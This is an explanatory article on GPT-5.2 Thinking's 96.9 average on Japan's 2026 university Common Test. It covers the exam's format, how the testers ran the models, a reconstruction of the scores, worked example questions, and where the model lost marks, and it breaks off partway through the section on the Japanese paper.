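# GPT-5.2 Thinking on Japan's 2026 university entrance exam

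## Japan's Common Test and the January 2026 result

OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 Thinking averaged 96.9 out of 100 on the January 2026 Common Test for University Admissions, Japan's national university entrance exam. Roughly half a million people apply to take the Common Test each year. The newspaper Nikkei and the Tokyo startup LifePrompt tested the model on 15 of the exam's subjects, and it earned full marks in nine. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro averaged 91.4 on the same 15. Human candidates averaged an estimated 58.1. The figures come from Nikkei, and Bursa's *AI models outperform human candidates in Japanese university admissions* reports them in English via the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

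Nikkei published its report on 20 January, two days after the exam ended. The averages are based on scores converted to a 100-point scale in every subject, according to GMT8 Press' *Participating in the Japanese college entrance exam and achieving good results* (2026). A story on the same test by the news agency Kyodo, published in Japan Today as *ChatGPT gets full marks in 9 Japan unified university entrance exam subjects*, rounds the score to 97 percent. Kyodo adds that these were the first full marks for ChatGPT, the chatbot through which OpenAI offers the model to the public. The human figure could only be an estimate then, because the exam's organiser was not due to release its first provisional averages until 21 January and the final ones until 5 February.

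### Who runs the exam and who sits it

Japan has had a shared university entrance exam since 1979. The Common Test is its third version and replaced the National Center Test in 2021. It is held over one weekend in January, which in 2026 was January 17 and 18.

The National Center for University Entrance Examinations, a public agency, organises the exam with the universities that use it. The agency's rules for 2026 give the exam two purposes: to judge how well applicants have mastered basic high school content, and to gauge the abilities they need for university study (*令和８年度大学入学者選抜に係る大学入学共通テスト実施要項*, 2025). Everyone answers the same questions on the same days. The agency prepares and prints the papers, marks the answers and sends the scores to the universities. The universities supply the rooms and invigilators, and lend the agency staff to help write the questions. In January 2025 the exam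 ran at 651 sites (National Center for University Entrance Examinations, *令和７年度大学入学共通テスト 実施結果①*, 2025).

Obunsha's *共通テスト志願者数は昨年並みの49.6万人！* (2025), from the education publisher, reports that 496,237 people applied for the 2026 exam. Of these, 420,311 were in their last year of high school, and most of the others had already graduated and were trying again for a place. About 464,000 people sat the exam, including those who took the make-up papers a week later, according to the publisher's review of the results, *2026年共通テストの結果を総まとめ！* (2026). The same review reports that 44.1 percent of final-year students applied. The human average therefore describes a large group of people who had already chosen to compete for university places, not Japanese 18-year-olds in general.

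The scores go to 813 institutions. By the agency's count, 699 are universities and 114 are junior colleges, which offer shorter courses. Every national and public university takes part, as do about 86 percent of private ones, though private universities commonly also admit students by other routes.

### Twenty-one subjects, of which nobody takes more than nine

The exam offers 21 subjects in seven areas: Japanese, geography and history, civics, mathematics, science, foreign languages, and information (computing and data). The table puts geography and history in one row with civics because candidates choose from both areas in the same time slot.

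| Area | Subjects on offer | Answering time per subject | Points per subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Japanese | 90 minutes | 200 |
| Geography and history; civics | Geography; Japanese history; world history; public affairs and ethics; public affairs, politics and economics; a combined paper on the compulsory courses | 60 minutes | 100 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics I and A; Mathematics I; Mathematics II, B and C | 70 minutes | 100 |
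| Science | Physics; Chemistry; Biology; Earth science; a combined paper on the basic courses | 60 minutes | 100 |
| Foreign languages | English; German; French; Chinese; Korean | English: 80 minutes of reading and 30 of listening; others: 80 minutes | 200 |
| Information | Information I | 60 minutes | 100 |

The official list counts English once, although reading and listening are two papers with separate scores of 100 points each.

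Candidates choose the subjects that their intended course requires. They can take at most nine: two from geography, history and civics, two from mathematics, two from science, one foreign language, Japanese and Information I. No candidate could therefore have taken all 15 subjects that the model answered, and the 58.1 is an average over groups of people who chose different papers.

Applicants to national and public universities usually take eight subjects: Japanese, two mathematics papers, English, Information I, and three more from science, geography, history and civics. Of those last three, students planning to study science typically take two in science, while those planning to study humanities take two in geography, history and civics. The eight subjects are worth 1,000 points in total. Obunsha found that nearly six in ten 2026 examinees took eight or more subjects. About a fifth took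 only three.

### The answer format

Candidates answer by filling in marks on a machine-read sheet, without writing any sentences. Most questions are multiple choice, and candidates mark the number of the correct option.

Mathematics also has a second format, in which the question prints a statement with labelled boxes, each standing for a single digit or a minus sign. A candidate whose answer is 37 marks a 3 for the first box and a 7 for the second. A blind guess at a two-digit number is right about one time in a hundred, compared with one in four for a question with four options. The balance between the two formats shifts from year to year. In the 2026 paper on Mathematics II, B and C, Obunsha counted 66 answers that candidates chose from a list, up from 45 the year before. Chemistry has sometimes had boxes for the result of a calculation, but it had none in 2026.

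The Common Test is machine-marked but requires a lot of reading. The official rules call for questions that test thinking and judgement as well as knowledge, and in practice this means candidates must work through many sources. The 2026 history, geography and civics papers included documents, graphs, maps, photographs and paintings, and according to Obunsha they rewarded understanding why events mattered more than remembering dates. The Japanese paper had five parts: an argumentative text, a piece of fiction with a reader's notes and a dialogue about it, a practical text presented as a student's work, a passage of classical Japanese and a passage of classical Chinese. In English listening, candidates had to sort the information in conversations and a lecture. Some questions in Information I would have been new to every candidate, but the text gave enough guidance that anyone who read it carefully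 and had enough time could reach the answer.

This format makes the exam convenient for testing a language model. The agency publishes the questions, the correct answers and the points for each soon after the exam. Under a notice from Nagasaki Prefecture (2025), the press can get each question booklet even earlier, as soon as that paper ends. Once the answers are out, anyone can give the questions to a model and check its answers, and no examiner has to judge explanations. But only the final answers are scored, so a model or human candidate that reaches the correct option by a faulty argument earns the same points as one that reasons soundly.

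### From the score to a university place

After the Common Test, most applicants to national and public universities also take a second-stage exam, which each university sets for itself. In 2026 the main round began on 25 February, and later rounds followed from 8 and 12 March, according to the education ministry's table of applications, *令和８年度国公立大学入学者選抜確定志願状況* (MEXT, 2026). National universities received about 2.8 applications for each place in the main round.

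The second stage tests fewer subjects in more depth. In *共通テスト徹底解剖セミナー*, a seminar for applicants, the education company Benesse tells them to expect up to eight subjects on the Common Test, then one to three areas, or an essay, in the university's own exam. It advises them to practise composing answers for the second stage, among other things. Such answers need human markers, so when LifePrompt later gave GPT-5.2 Thinking the second-stage exams of the universities of Tokyo and Kyoto, it had to bring in teachers from Kawaijuku, a large chain of exam preparation schools, to grade the essays, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT passes Japan top universities' entrance exams with highest scores*.

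Each university decides how much weight to give the Common Test. The University of Tokyo combines the Common Test score with its own exam for a total of 550 points. One admission route at the private Nihon University (2025) gives 200 points to each exam, for a total of 400.

Candidates cannot look up their official Common Test scores until April, after the second-stage exams are over. They have to note their answers during the exam, mark themselves against the published key and use that total to decide where to apply. Preparation schools such as Kawaijuku help by estimating the score that each course is likely to require. A high Common Test score improves a candidate's chances at a leading university but does not guarantee a place, so GPT-5.2 Thinking's score of 96.9 would not be enough to secure one either.

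### The testers

Nikkei (Nihon Keizai Shimbun) is a Japanese financial daily. LifePrompt, an AI company led by Satoshi Endo, tested ChatGPT on the Common Test every year from 2024 through 2026. Nikkei and LifePrompt worked together again in spring 2026, this time with Kawaijuku as a partner, on the University of Tokyo's second-stage exam, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores*.

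LifePrompt has an interest in the results. Citing the spring results, Endo told Kyodo that companies should adopt AI based on how they will operate in 10 or 20 years. This interest matters less for the Common Test than it might elsewhere, because the questions and answer key are public and checking answers against the key is mechanical. The testers used judgement mainly in deciding how to present the papers to the models and which subjects to include in the average.

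### The model

GPT-5.2 Thinking is a reasoning model, which means it was trained to generate a long stretch of working before its final answer. Any language model produces text in small pieces, each of which depends on all the text before it, so the answer can build on the working. An ordinary model starts its answer immediately and has to get a hard calculation right almost at the first attempt. A reasoning model might set up an equation, solve it, find that the result contradicts a figure in the question, and try another method before answering. Much of the training consists of practice on problems with checkable answers, which reinforces the kinds of working that lead to correct ones. The approach suits an exam like the Common Test, where a mathematics question may have a chain of boxes and a wrong digit in the first can make every later answer wrong.

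The extra reasoning takes time and computing power, so OpenAI sells the model in several versions. Its announcement of 11 December 2025, *Introducing GPT‑5.2*, presents Instant for everyday requests, Thinking for harder work such as mathematics and logic "step by step", and Pro for difficult questions that justify a longer wait. Developers can also adjust how much reasoning Thinking does. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* notes that the release came only weeks after Google's Gemini 3. It also came five weeks before the exam, so the questions could not have been in the model's training data.

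In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Thinking was among the strongest publicly available models. OpenAI had reported that, at the highest reasoning effort, it got a perfect score on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, and 92.4 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Full marks on a high school mathematics paper were therefore to be expected, but it was harder to predict how the model would handle long Japanese texts and printed figures. OpenAI has replaced it several times since. The company's frontier model in December 2026 is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as built for its users' hardest projects.

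## How the models were tested and how the average was worked out

Nikkei and LifePrompt gave the exam papers to GPT-5.2 Thinking, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which averaged 91 percent. Each model answered 15 main subjects within the exam's time limits, according to *日 대입시험서 챗GPT 9과목 '만점'…제미나이 꺾었다*, an account of Nikkei's article in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo.

Slides by LifePrompt (2025) list a first trial on the Common Test in July 2023 and further rounds in January 2024 and January 2025, so the January 2026 test was the company's fourth on that exam. The slides also list two attempts at the University of Tokyo's own exam. LifePrompt says in the slides that it chose entrance exams because they are a yardstick many Japanese people know.

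### One question, from the booklet to the score

All three models had trouble with geography questions that required candidates to combine a graph with a colour-coded map of Japan's 47 prefectures. A typed copy of such a question would have included the wording and the options but not the colours. Nikkei's analysis, as Bursa reports it, covers how well the models read maps, graphs and geometric figures, so the testers presumably supplied images or the booklet's own files, at least for questions with figures. A model that accepts images converts them into numerical codes and processes these together with the codes for the text. This conversion can lose fine detail.

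The model then produced its working and its answer. Dong-Ilbo's *日수능시험 치른 챗GPT와 제미나이…승자는 누구?* (2026), another Korean account, gives the time from entering the questions to getting the finished answers. Gemini and Claude took about 4 minutes for their quickest subjects and about 20 for slow ones such as mathematics and Japanese. GPT-5.2 Thinking took two to three times as long, which would put its slowest papers at 40 minutes to an hour. Candidates get 70 minutes for a mathematics paper and 90 for Japanese, so the time limit probably didn't lower the model's score.

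Japan Today reports that the testers blocked the model's access to search engines during the test, so it had to answer from what it had learned in training. The block was essential because a model with search access could have copied the published answers.

The testers marked the answers against the agency's key. Marks are awarded by scoring unit, which is either a single answer or a group of linked answers that earns marks only if all of them are correct. Because scoring units carry different numbers of marks, the share of marks earned can differ from the share of questions answered correctly. Kyodo and the Korean papers call the 97 percent an accuracy rate, whereas Toyo Keizai's *正答率97％！ 最新｢GPT-5.2｣が大学入学共通テストでたたき出した"驚愕の数字"が示唆する《AI脅威論》では済まされない現実* uses the Japanese term for a share of marks in its text. The testers almost certainly calculated the share of marks, since Nikkei compares the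 figure with candidates' average scores.

The news reports on the test do not specify the prompt, the reasoning effort, the number of runs, the format in which the models received the listening paper, or whether the models could run code.

Dong-A Ilbo reports a score of 97 for English reading, and Segye Ilbo reports 96.5 for English as a whole. The reading and listening papers carry equal marks, so the listening score must have been about 96. If the models received a recording, that score measures how well they understand speech. If they received the script, they took a second reading test, which was easier than the listening test candidates faced because a model can go back to any line.

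Code is useful mainly for mathematics. A model that can run code can write a short program to answer a probability question by counting every case, or to check an algebraic result by substituting numbers. Candidates have to do this work by hand. OpenAI advertised GPT-5.2 as better at using tools, so it may have used code here. However, it already had a perfect score on the 2025 AIME problems, so it would hardly have needed to.

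Raising an already high reasoning effort would probably have added little to the score. OpenAI's *運用 GPT‑5.2 推動科學與數學進步* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 93.2 percent on GPQA Diamond's science questions, less than a point above Thinking at its highest setting. A low setting could have reduced the score, but the long answering times make it unlikely that one was used.

### Which 15 subjects

Together, the reports name 12 of the 15 exam papers. Segye Ilbo and Dong-A Ilbo mention Japanese, English, geography, Japanese history, physics, chemistry, both main mathematics papers, basic physics, basic biology, and politics and economics. Kyodo adds Information I. The other three have to be inferred.

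Bursa describes the 15 papers tested as the most popular, but they cannot be the 15 that had more than 30,000 candidates. There are 15 only if English reading and listening count separately and the basic science papers count as one, whereas m24.ru's *ChatGPT набрал высший балл по 9 предметам на вступительном экзамене* names basic physics and basic biology separately among the model's full marks. Basic physics also had only 18,486 candidates. Even so, the mean of the confirmed averages for those 15 is 57.9, close to the 58.1 that Nikkei gave for human candidates.

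It seems more likely that the testers counted each basic science paper as a separate subject, although the exam's official list combines them. There are four of these papers, each worth 50 marks, and candidates who choose them answer two. Adding basic chemistry, basic earth science and world history to the 12 named subjects gives 15 subjects and a total of exactly 1,500 marks. The averages below are the confirmed figures Obunsha published in February, and the last column is based on the scores in the news reports.

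| Subject | Marks available | Candidates' average | Marks lost by GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 200 | 116.37 | about 20 |
| English, reading and listening | 200 | 117.46 | 7 |
| Geography | 100 | 61.87 | 9 |
| Japanese history | 100 | 62.29 | 3 |
| World history (inferred) | 100 | 60.88 | not reported |
| Public affairs, politics and economics | 100 | 63.59 | 0 |
| Mathematics I and A | 100 | 47.20 | 0 |
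| Mathematics II, B and C | 100 | 54.52 | 0 |
| Physics | 100 | 45.55 | not reported |
| Chemistry | 100 | 56.86 | 0 |
| Basic physics | 50 | 34.68 | 0 |
| Basic chemistry (inferred) | 50 | 28.58 | not reported |
| Basic biology | 50 | 36.46 | 0 |
| Basic earth science (inferred) | 50 | 28.17 | not reported |
| Information I | 100 | 56.59 | 0 |
| Total | 1,500 | 871.07 | 46 or 47 |

The candidates' averages add up to 871.07 out of 1,500, or 58.1 percent, the same as Nikkei's figure. This is good evidence for the list but not proof. Nikkei's figure was an estimate, so some of the agreement may be luck. Other lists also fit; for example, counting English as two subjects and leaving out basic earth science also gives 58.1 percent.

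### How the marks add up to 96.9

The model averaged 96.9 out of 100 across 15 subjects, so it lost an average of 3.1 points per subject, or 46.5 in total. It got full marks in nine subjects and lost all of those points in the other six. How the lost points divide among the six depends on whether a 200-mark paper counts for more than a 50-mark one in the average.

GMT8 Press describes the average as converted to 100 points per subject. This most naturally means that the testers turned each subject's score into a percentage and took the mean of the 15 percentages. Japanese, at 90, would then account for 10 of the 46.5 points lost, leaving 36.5 for the other five subjects that lost points. Geography lost 9, English 3.5 and Japanese history 3, so the last two subjects would have lost 21 between them, for an average score of 89.5. That conflicts with Kyodo's report that Japanese was the model's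 worst subject at 90. Rounding in the published figures could just about remove the contradiction, but at least one of the two subjects would still fall below geography's 91. That would fit poorly with Nikkei's analysis, which identifies Japanese and geography as the weak subjects.

The figures fit better if the testers added up the marks and divided the total by 15. As 1,500 marks were available, this also gives a score out of 100 per subject, which would explain the wording. The model would then have lost about 20 marks in Japanese, because that paper is worth 200, and 7 in English. With 9 lost in geography and 3 in Japanese history, the known losses come to 39. That leaves only 7 or 8 lost marks for the last two subjects, which must be two of the four marked "not reported" in the table. Japanese would account for more than two fifths of all the marks lost.

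On the same basis, Gemini's average of 91.4 corresponds to 1,371 marks, a loss of 129. It lost 37 of those marks in physics, where it scored 81, and geography, where it scored 82. Claude's average is available only as a rounded 91 percent, so it lost roughly 135 marks.

The choice of method changes the headline figure by less than a point. If the reconstruction is right, equal weights would have given GPT-5.2 Thinking an average between 97.3 and 97.8, and human candidates an average of 58.8.

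Kyodo also reports a second average, also 97 percent, for only the subjects typically chosen by applicants to Humanities I, the University of Tokyo stream leading mainly to law. Those subjects are worth 1,000 marks. The model lost about 30 marks in Japanese, English and Japanese history, so its average would be 97 percent if it lost almost nothing in the rest. Kyodo gives the scores of 66 percent for 2024 and 91 percent for 2025 for this narrower average, although Bursa presents them alongside the 15-subject one.

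### What the model could have seen beforehand

Companies often train language models on text that includes test questions, so a model may recall an answer instead of working it out. GPT-5.2 Thinking cannot have seen these exact questions in training, because it came out five weeks before the exam.

Some of the material may well have been familiar to GPT-5.2 Thinking, though. Past papers from the Common Test and its predecessors are widely available, often with worked solutions, and a model trained on large amounts of Japanese text has probably processed many of them. Human candidates also practise on past papers, but on far fewer. Familiarity with the format helps both and is part of what the exam ordinarily rewards.

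The Japanese paper uses published fiction and classical works, and the 2026 passage of classical Japanese consisted of two extracts from a single work. If the training data included a modern translation or a commentary, the model had help understanding the passage that candidates in the exam hall did not, although the questions were new. The model did worst in Japanese, so any advantage from knowing the texts did not make up for its other difficulties in that subject.

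Recall is a poor explanation for a high score in physics. Obunsha notes that the 2026 paper had a noticeable number of questions rarely found in textbooks or workbooks, which candidates could not answer from memory alone. The candidates' average fell to 45.55, the subject's lowest ever. If the reconstruction above is right, GPT-5.2 Thinking lost at most 9 marks on that paper.

### How much a single run can show

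A language model normally chooses each piece of its text partly at random from the options it rates as likely, so it may reason differently and give a different answer if asked the same question twice. Testers can measure this variation by running the exam several times and reporting the spread of scores. The reports on the Common Test give one score per model and subject, with no spread.

Ordinary variation between runs hardly affects the average. An answer worth 3 marks moves it by 0.2 points, so GPT-5.2 Thinking would stay near 97 even with a few lucky or unlucky answers. It leads Gemini by about 82 marks, which is more than such variation could explain. The order of Gemini and Claude is much less certain.

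The count of nine full marks is less stable. If, for illustration, a model had a 99 percent chance of getting each scoring unit right and a paper had 25 units, it would get full marks on that paper about 78 percent of the time. Its chance of getting full marks on all nine such papers would be only about one in ten. Seven full marks would be a more typical result, and a second run might have produced a different count without any change in the model's ability.

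The choice of model and its settings can also change the score a lot, as two tests on South Korea's university entrance exam, the CSAT, show. 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] "아스트라 100점 vs 루나 83점"…수능 국어 푼 챗GPT, 오답 들여다보니*, gave the Korean language paper in November 2026 to two OpenAI models that the public knows as "ChatGPT". Astra, the company's top model, answered all 45 questions correctly. Luna, built for speed and low cost, missed seven and scored 83. The next day Jung (2026), in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, reported that a paid Claude model had answered all 74 English reading and mathematics questions correctly, while the free version of ChatGPT got only 32 of the 46 mathematics questions right. Jung warned against treating the results as a controlled ranking, because timings, settings and tool use differed. In the Japanese test, at least, the three models are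 named exactly and all had to keep to the exam's time limits.

LifePrompt gave GPT-5.2 Thinking the University of Tokyo's second-stage papers that spring, and it again earned full marks in mathematics, according to Inquirer's *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities’ entrance exams*. The same company ran both tests, but the questions were new and required written solutions, so lucky multiple-choice guesses are an unlikely explanation for the January score.

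## The nine subjects with full marks

News reports identify seven of the nine subjects in which GPT-5.2 Thinking earned full marks. Japan Today names mathematics, chemistry, informatics (the exam's Information I), and politics and economy. Korean and Russian reports on Nikkei's article show that "mathematics" covers both main papers and add basic physics and basic biology.

Basic physics and basic biology are half-length papers, which mainly humanities students take. No report mentions the full biology paper, and it probably wasn't among the 15 subjects. The model answered the full physics paper, but no report gives its score.

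The other two full marks were probably in two of physics, world history, basic chemistry and basic earth science. The model seems to have lost 7 or 8 marks across the four. Most questions on these papers are worth 3 to 5 marks, so it probably got one question wrong in each of the other two papers. If so, two more correct answers would have given it eleven full marks.

Obunsha obtained success rates for every question from the records of all candidates. For each of the seven known papers, the table uses these rates to show the number of scoring units and the success rate on the hardest one.

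| Subject | Scoring units | Candidates who got the hardest unit right |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics I and A | 39 | 2.68% |
| Mathematics II, B and C | 50 or 51, depending on the questions chosen | 9.13% |
| Information I | 46 | 10.23% |
| Public affairs, politics and economics | 32 | 25.25% |
| Chemistry | 33 | 30.12% |
| Basic biology | 16 | 37.10% |
| Basic physics | 14 | 43.75% |

### What the papers ask for

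In the mathematics papers, candidates are guided through a method and then apply it on their own. In Mathematics II, B and C, for example, they fill in the blanks in a proof of a trigonometric formula and then use the formula to find the largest value of a function. In another question, they choose the sketch of a cubic curve that satisfies a list of conditions, and each new condition rules out more of the sketches. Fumihiko Kimura, who teaches mathematics at Kawaijuku, notes in *2026大学入試分析 数学* (2026) that this part of the paper involves hardly any calculation.

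Some short questions require candidates to reverse a familiar calculation. Only 22 percent of candidates correctly answered one in Mathematics I and A about outliers in swimming data. Students learn to calculate the interquartile range, which is the distance between the values a quarter and three quarters of the way through the sorted data, and to count as an outlier anything more than 1.5 times that distance below the lower value or above the upper one. The exam gave the two cut-offs and asked for the interquartile range. The cut-offs are four interquartile ranges apart (one in the middle and one and a half on each side), so the answer is the difference between them divided by four.

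Other questions are long. The probability question in the same paper, about a sports league, took up six pages, and the first blank was on the third page. Kimura points out that a reader who had trouble with the rules had to accept them and read on.

Chemistry mixes recall with calculation. One question, about an "alcohol rocket", looks strange but needs only the gas laws and the proportions in which substances react. Another introduces an unfamiliar reaction used to make a polymer called polyimide, and asks candidates to work back from the polymer's structure to its ingredients. The hardest unit concerns the equilibrium constant for turning an acid and an alcohol into an ester and water. This constant is the concentration of the ester times that of the water, divided by the concentrations of the acid and the alcohol. According to a review by Kawaijuku's science teachers, about 31 percent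 of candidates chose the answer that leaves out the water, roughly as many as got it right. They misapplied a familiar rule that is correct for dilute solutions, where the concentration of water barely changes.

The basic physics exam includes an experiment in which a smartphone app measures the magnetic field as a cart rolls past magnets. Each peak in the graph marks when the cart passes a magnet. Candidates read the timings, choose the graph that fits a steady or an increasing speed, and then find the acceleration from the slope of a speed-time graph, which four in five did correctly. They did worst on a recall question about the unit of electrical resistivity.

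The full physics paper, which may be one of the nine, was harder. One question compared two gases with the same pressure and volume but different temperatures. Their total internal energy is the same, but the hotter gas has fewer molecules, so its molecules have more energy on average. About 40 percent of candidates thought the energy per molecule was the same too, and only 12.5 percent chose the right answer.

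Information I included a program that simulates a queue at a school festival. Candidates had to trace the program line by line, keeping track of the value of each variable. Suppose an activity takes 5 minutes, one visitor can do it at a time, and three visitors arrive at minutes 0, 2 and 3. The second starts at minute 5 after waiting 3 minutes, and the third starts at minute 10 after waiting 7, which is the longest wait. With a 6-minute activity the longest wait is 9 minutes, and with a 7-minute activity it is 11. The exam's program tested different lengths and printed those that kept the longest wait under ten minutes. Candidates then had to rewrite one kind of loop as another, with the counter's starting value and increase on the right lines. About 20 percent got the last blank right.

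In the same paper, candidates had to convert between number bases using cross-stitch patterns, and to cut a bear out of one picture and place it on another by combining the pictures' binary numbers. AND gives a 1 only where both numbers have a 1, so a mask with 1s over the bear and 0s elsewhere keeps the bear and blanks out the rest. Kenji Kaga, who teaches the subject at Kawaijuku, thinks many candidates guessed at one of these questions when they could have tried a concrete value.

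Public affairs, politics and economics relies much less on calculation. Two of its questions have an unusual marking rule. Either of two options is acceptable as the first answer, but the second answer has to match it. About three quarters of candidates got each pair of answers right. Basic biology was the easiest of the seven papers, and candidates got 73 percent of its units right on average.

### A question about a triangle and a circle

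The second half of the first question in Mathematics I and A is an example of a chain of calculations. The published answers and Kimura's description fit the following problem.

A circle of radius 6 touches all three sides of a triangle PQR. The distance from corner P to the point where the circle touches either side meeting at P is 12. The corresponding distance from corner Q is 9. What is the distance from corner R?

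1. Join the centre of the circle to the two touching points nearest P. This gives a four-sided figure with two sides of 12 and two of 6. A radius meets a tangent at a right angle, so the line from P to the centre cuts the figure into two right-angled triangles, each with an area of ½ × 12 × 6 = 36. The whole figure has an area of 72.

2. Now cut the same figure along the line between the two touching points. One piece has two sides of 12 with the angle P between them. The other has two sides of 6 with the angle at the centre between them. These angles add up to 180 degrees, so they have the same sine. The area is therefore ½ × 12 × 12 × sin P + ½ × 6 × 6 × sin P, or 90 sin P. Since the area is 72, sin P is 4/5. About 46 percent of candidates got this far.

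3. Do the same at Q, with sides of 9 and 6. The first cut gives an area of 54 and the second gives 58.5 sin Q, so sin Q is 12/13. About 44 percent got this right.

4. By the sine rule, the sides of a triangle are in proportion to the sines of the angles opposite them. PR is opposite Q, and QR is opposite P. So PR : QR = 12/13 : 4/5 = 15 : 13. The success rate fell to 28 percent here, and Kimura suspects that many candidates did not think of the sine rule.

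5. Call the unknown distance x. The two tangents from a corner have equal length, so PR is 12 + x and QR is 9 + x. The ratio gives 13 × (12 + x) = 15 × (9 + x), or 156 + 13x = 135 + 15x, and x is 21/2. About 26 percent reached this answer.

In one more unit, worth 4 marks, candidates then had to repeat the whole method on a new case without guidance. Kimura says the numbers were fairly tidy but there was a lot of work. Only 2.68 percent of candidates got it right, the lowest rate Obunsha found across 19 major subjects.

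The other questions in the paper also ended with units that few candidates got right. The last unit of the geometry question, on a triangular pyramid, had a success rate of 6.25 percent. The last unit of the league question gave 2 marks only if all six boxes were right, and 3.07 percent of candidates managed it.

These rates reflect time pressure as well as difficulty. Kimura thinks the unexpectedly abstract first half left candidates too little time for the second. GPT-5.2 Thinking had time to spare, so it could put as much work into the last units as the first.

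### What a perfect paper demands

Full marks in Mathematics I and A require getting all 39 units right. At most about 9,200 of the 343,000 candidates can have done this, because no more than that got the hardest unit right.

A perfect score can be unlikely even when accuracy on each unit is high. If mistakes on different units are independent, the chance of a perfect score is the accuracy per unit raised to the 39th power.

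| Accuracy per unit | One perfect paper of 39 units | Nine perfect papers of 39 units |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14% | practically 0% |
| 99% | 68% | 3% |
| 99.9% | 96% | 70% |

By this estimate, a model that gets one unit in a hundred wrong would rarely produce nine perfect papers, while one that gets one in a thousand wrong usually would. The real papers were somewhat shorter on average. The seven known ones have about 230 units in total, and the other two bring that to between 260 and 285, depending on which they were. With these totals, the first model's chance of nine perfect papers rises from 3 percent to 6 or 7 percent.

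The nine perfect scores do not show that the model's accuracy was close to 99.9 percent, because mistakes are not independent. In the triangle question, a wrong value for sin P leads to a wrong ratio and then a wrong final answer. In the league question, a model that misunderstands the rules could lose most of the 20 marks at once, while one that understands them is likely to get several units right in a row. A weakness can also affect a whole subject or several subjects, as when GPT-5.2 Thinking lost marks in geography by misreading maps.

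When mistakes come in groups, more papers have none. If the 39 units formed 13 chains of three, each either entirely right or entirely wrong, then at 99 percent accuracy the chance of a perfect paper would rise from 68 to 88 percent, and the chance of nine perfect papers from 3 to 31 percent. Mistakes on real papers don't group this neatly, but a model with an error rate well above one in a thousand could clearly still get full marks in nine subjects.

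The model got all of the roughly 230 units in the seven known papers right, but this section includes those papers only because it made no mistakes on them. Its accuracy on the whole exam was lower.

### Why checkable steps help

LifePrompt's Satoshi Endo told Kyodo that the model got full marks in mathematics because AI had become better at processing and reading, Japan Today reports. OpenAI says strong mathematical reasoning lets its model follow logic over many steps, keep quantities consistent and avoid small errors that build up. OpenAI is describing its own product, but the description fits the kind of question on the Common Test.

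The triangle question shows how a model can catch such errors. If x is 21/2, the sides of the triangle are 21, 22.5 and 19.5. Half the perimeter times the radius of the circle gives an area of 31.5 × 6 = 189. Heron's formula, which uses only the lengths of the sides, also gives 189. If the model had made a mistake in step 3, the two areas would almost certainly have differed, and it could have gone back to look for the mistake. The answer boxes provide a cruder check, because an answer with a square root must be wrong if they have room only for a fraction.

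A reasoning model can run such checks as it works, and training reinforces them because a model that catches its mistakes reaches the correct answer more often. Much of chemistry, physics and programming allows similar checks: atoms must balance across a reaction, units must match, and a program traced twice must give the same result. A question about what a character in a story feels has no equivalent test, and two options may still seem defensible after a long analysis.

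The same contrast was larger on the University of Tokyo's own exam, where the model earned full marks in mathematics but only 25 percent on essay-style questions in subjects such as world history, according to The Straits Times. Some of that gap may come from having to write an essay for a human marker instead of choosing an answer, so it does not isolate the effect of checking.

Checking cannot explain all nine full marks. Politics and economics has few calculations to verify, and much of basic biology tests factual knowledge. In those subjects, the model probably benefited more from broad knowledge and from questions whose wording and data allow only one answer.

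### The ceiling effect

A test has a ceiling effect when the strongest test-takers can reach the top score so easily that their scores no longer reflect the differences between them. If mistakes were independent, a model that was 99.9 percent accurate per unit would get full marks in Mathematics I and A about 96 percent of the time, and a model that made a tenth as many mistakes would do so 99.6 percent of the time. The improvement would be large for anyone who has to rely on the second model's calculations, but it would hardly change the exam results.

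The Korean test that Jung ran shows the effect within a single exam. The free version of ChatGPT did much worse than the paid Claude model in mathematics, but both answered all 28 English reading questions correctly. The English paper alone would not have revealed any difference between them.

Harder exams can measure more of a model's ability, but only until models get full marks on those too. Kimura says a problem about the divisors of whole numbers in the University of Tokyo's 2026 mathematics paper for science applicants was so difficult that candidates could hardly solve it in the time allowed. GPT-5.2 Thinking's full marks there show that its mathematical ability is well beyond what the Common Test can measure. By July 2026, AI models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had each scored 100 percent at the world's most prestigious mathematics contest, according to Japan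 Today's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*.

The ceiling also limits the 15-subject average. However capable a later model was, it could score at most 3.1 points higher than GPT-5.2 Thinking, and it could gain those points only in the six subjects where GPT-5.2 Thinking made mistakes.

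## Where GPT-5.2 Thinking lost marks: Japanese and geography

GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 90 percent in Japanese and 91 percent in geography, and these two subjects probably account for about 29 of the 46 or 47 marks it lost. According to Dong-A Ilbo, Nikkei found that mistakes in the same two subjects stood out for all three models. News reports don't give the numbers of the questions it got wrong, so the marks each question carries are the only way to narrow them down. This works surprisingly well for geography but leaves many possibilities open for Japanese.

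### The Japanese paper

The paper has 37 answers in five parts. The table is based on Obunsha's records of 438,156 candidates.

| Part | Marks | Answers | Marks per answer | Share of marks candidates earned | Success rate on the hardest question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative text | 45 | 10 | 2 or 7 | 63.86% | 42.40% |
| Fiction | 45 | 7 | 6 or 7 | 69.86% | 52.77% |
| Practical text | 20 | 5 | 3 to 5 | 61.04% | 29.96% (two answers, both right) |
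| Classical Japanese | 45 | 7 | 5 to 8 | 45.68% | 35.09% |
| Classical Chinese | 45 | 8 | 4 to 8 | 52.08% | 17.48% |

Candidates earned about two thirds of the marks on the three modern texts and just under half on the two classical ones. Japanese students learn to read classical Chinese by rearranging it into Japanese word order, using small marks printed beside the characters. Only 17.48 percent of candidates got the third question on the classical Chinese text right. Random guessing among the five options would have given 20 percent, so at least one wrong option must have looked convincing.

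The model's rounded score of 90 percent means it lost 19 to 21 marks. No answer is worth more than 8 marks, so it got at least three wrong. It could have got as many as eight wrong if its mistakes were mainly on the answers worth the fewest marks, such as the five 2-mark ones at the start, which are traditionally about kanji (the characters Japanese borrowed from Chinese).

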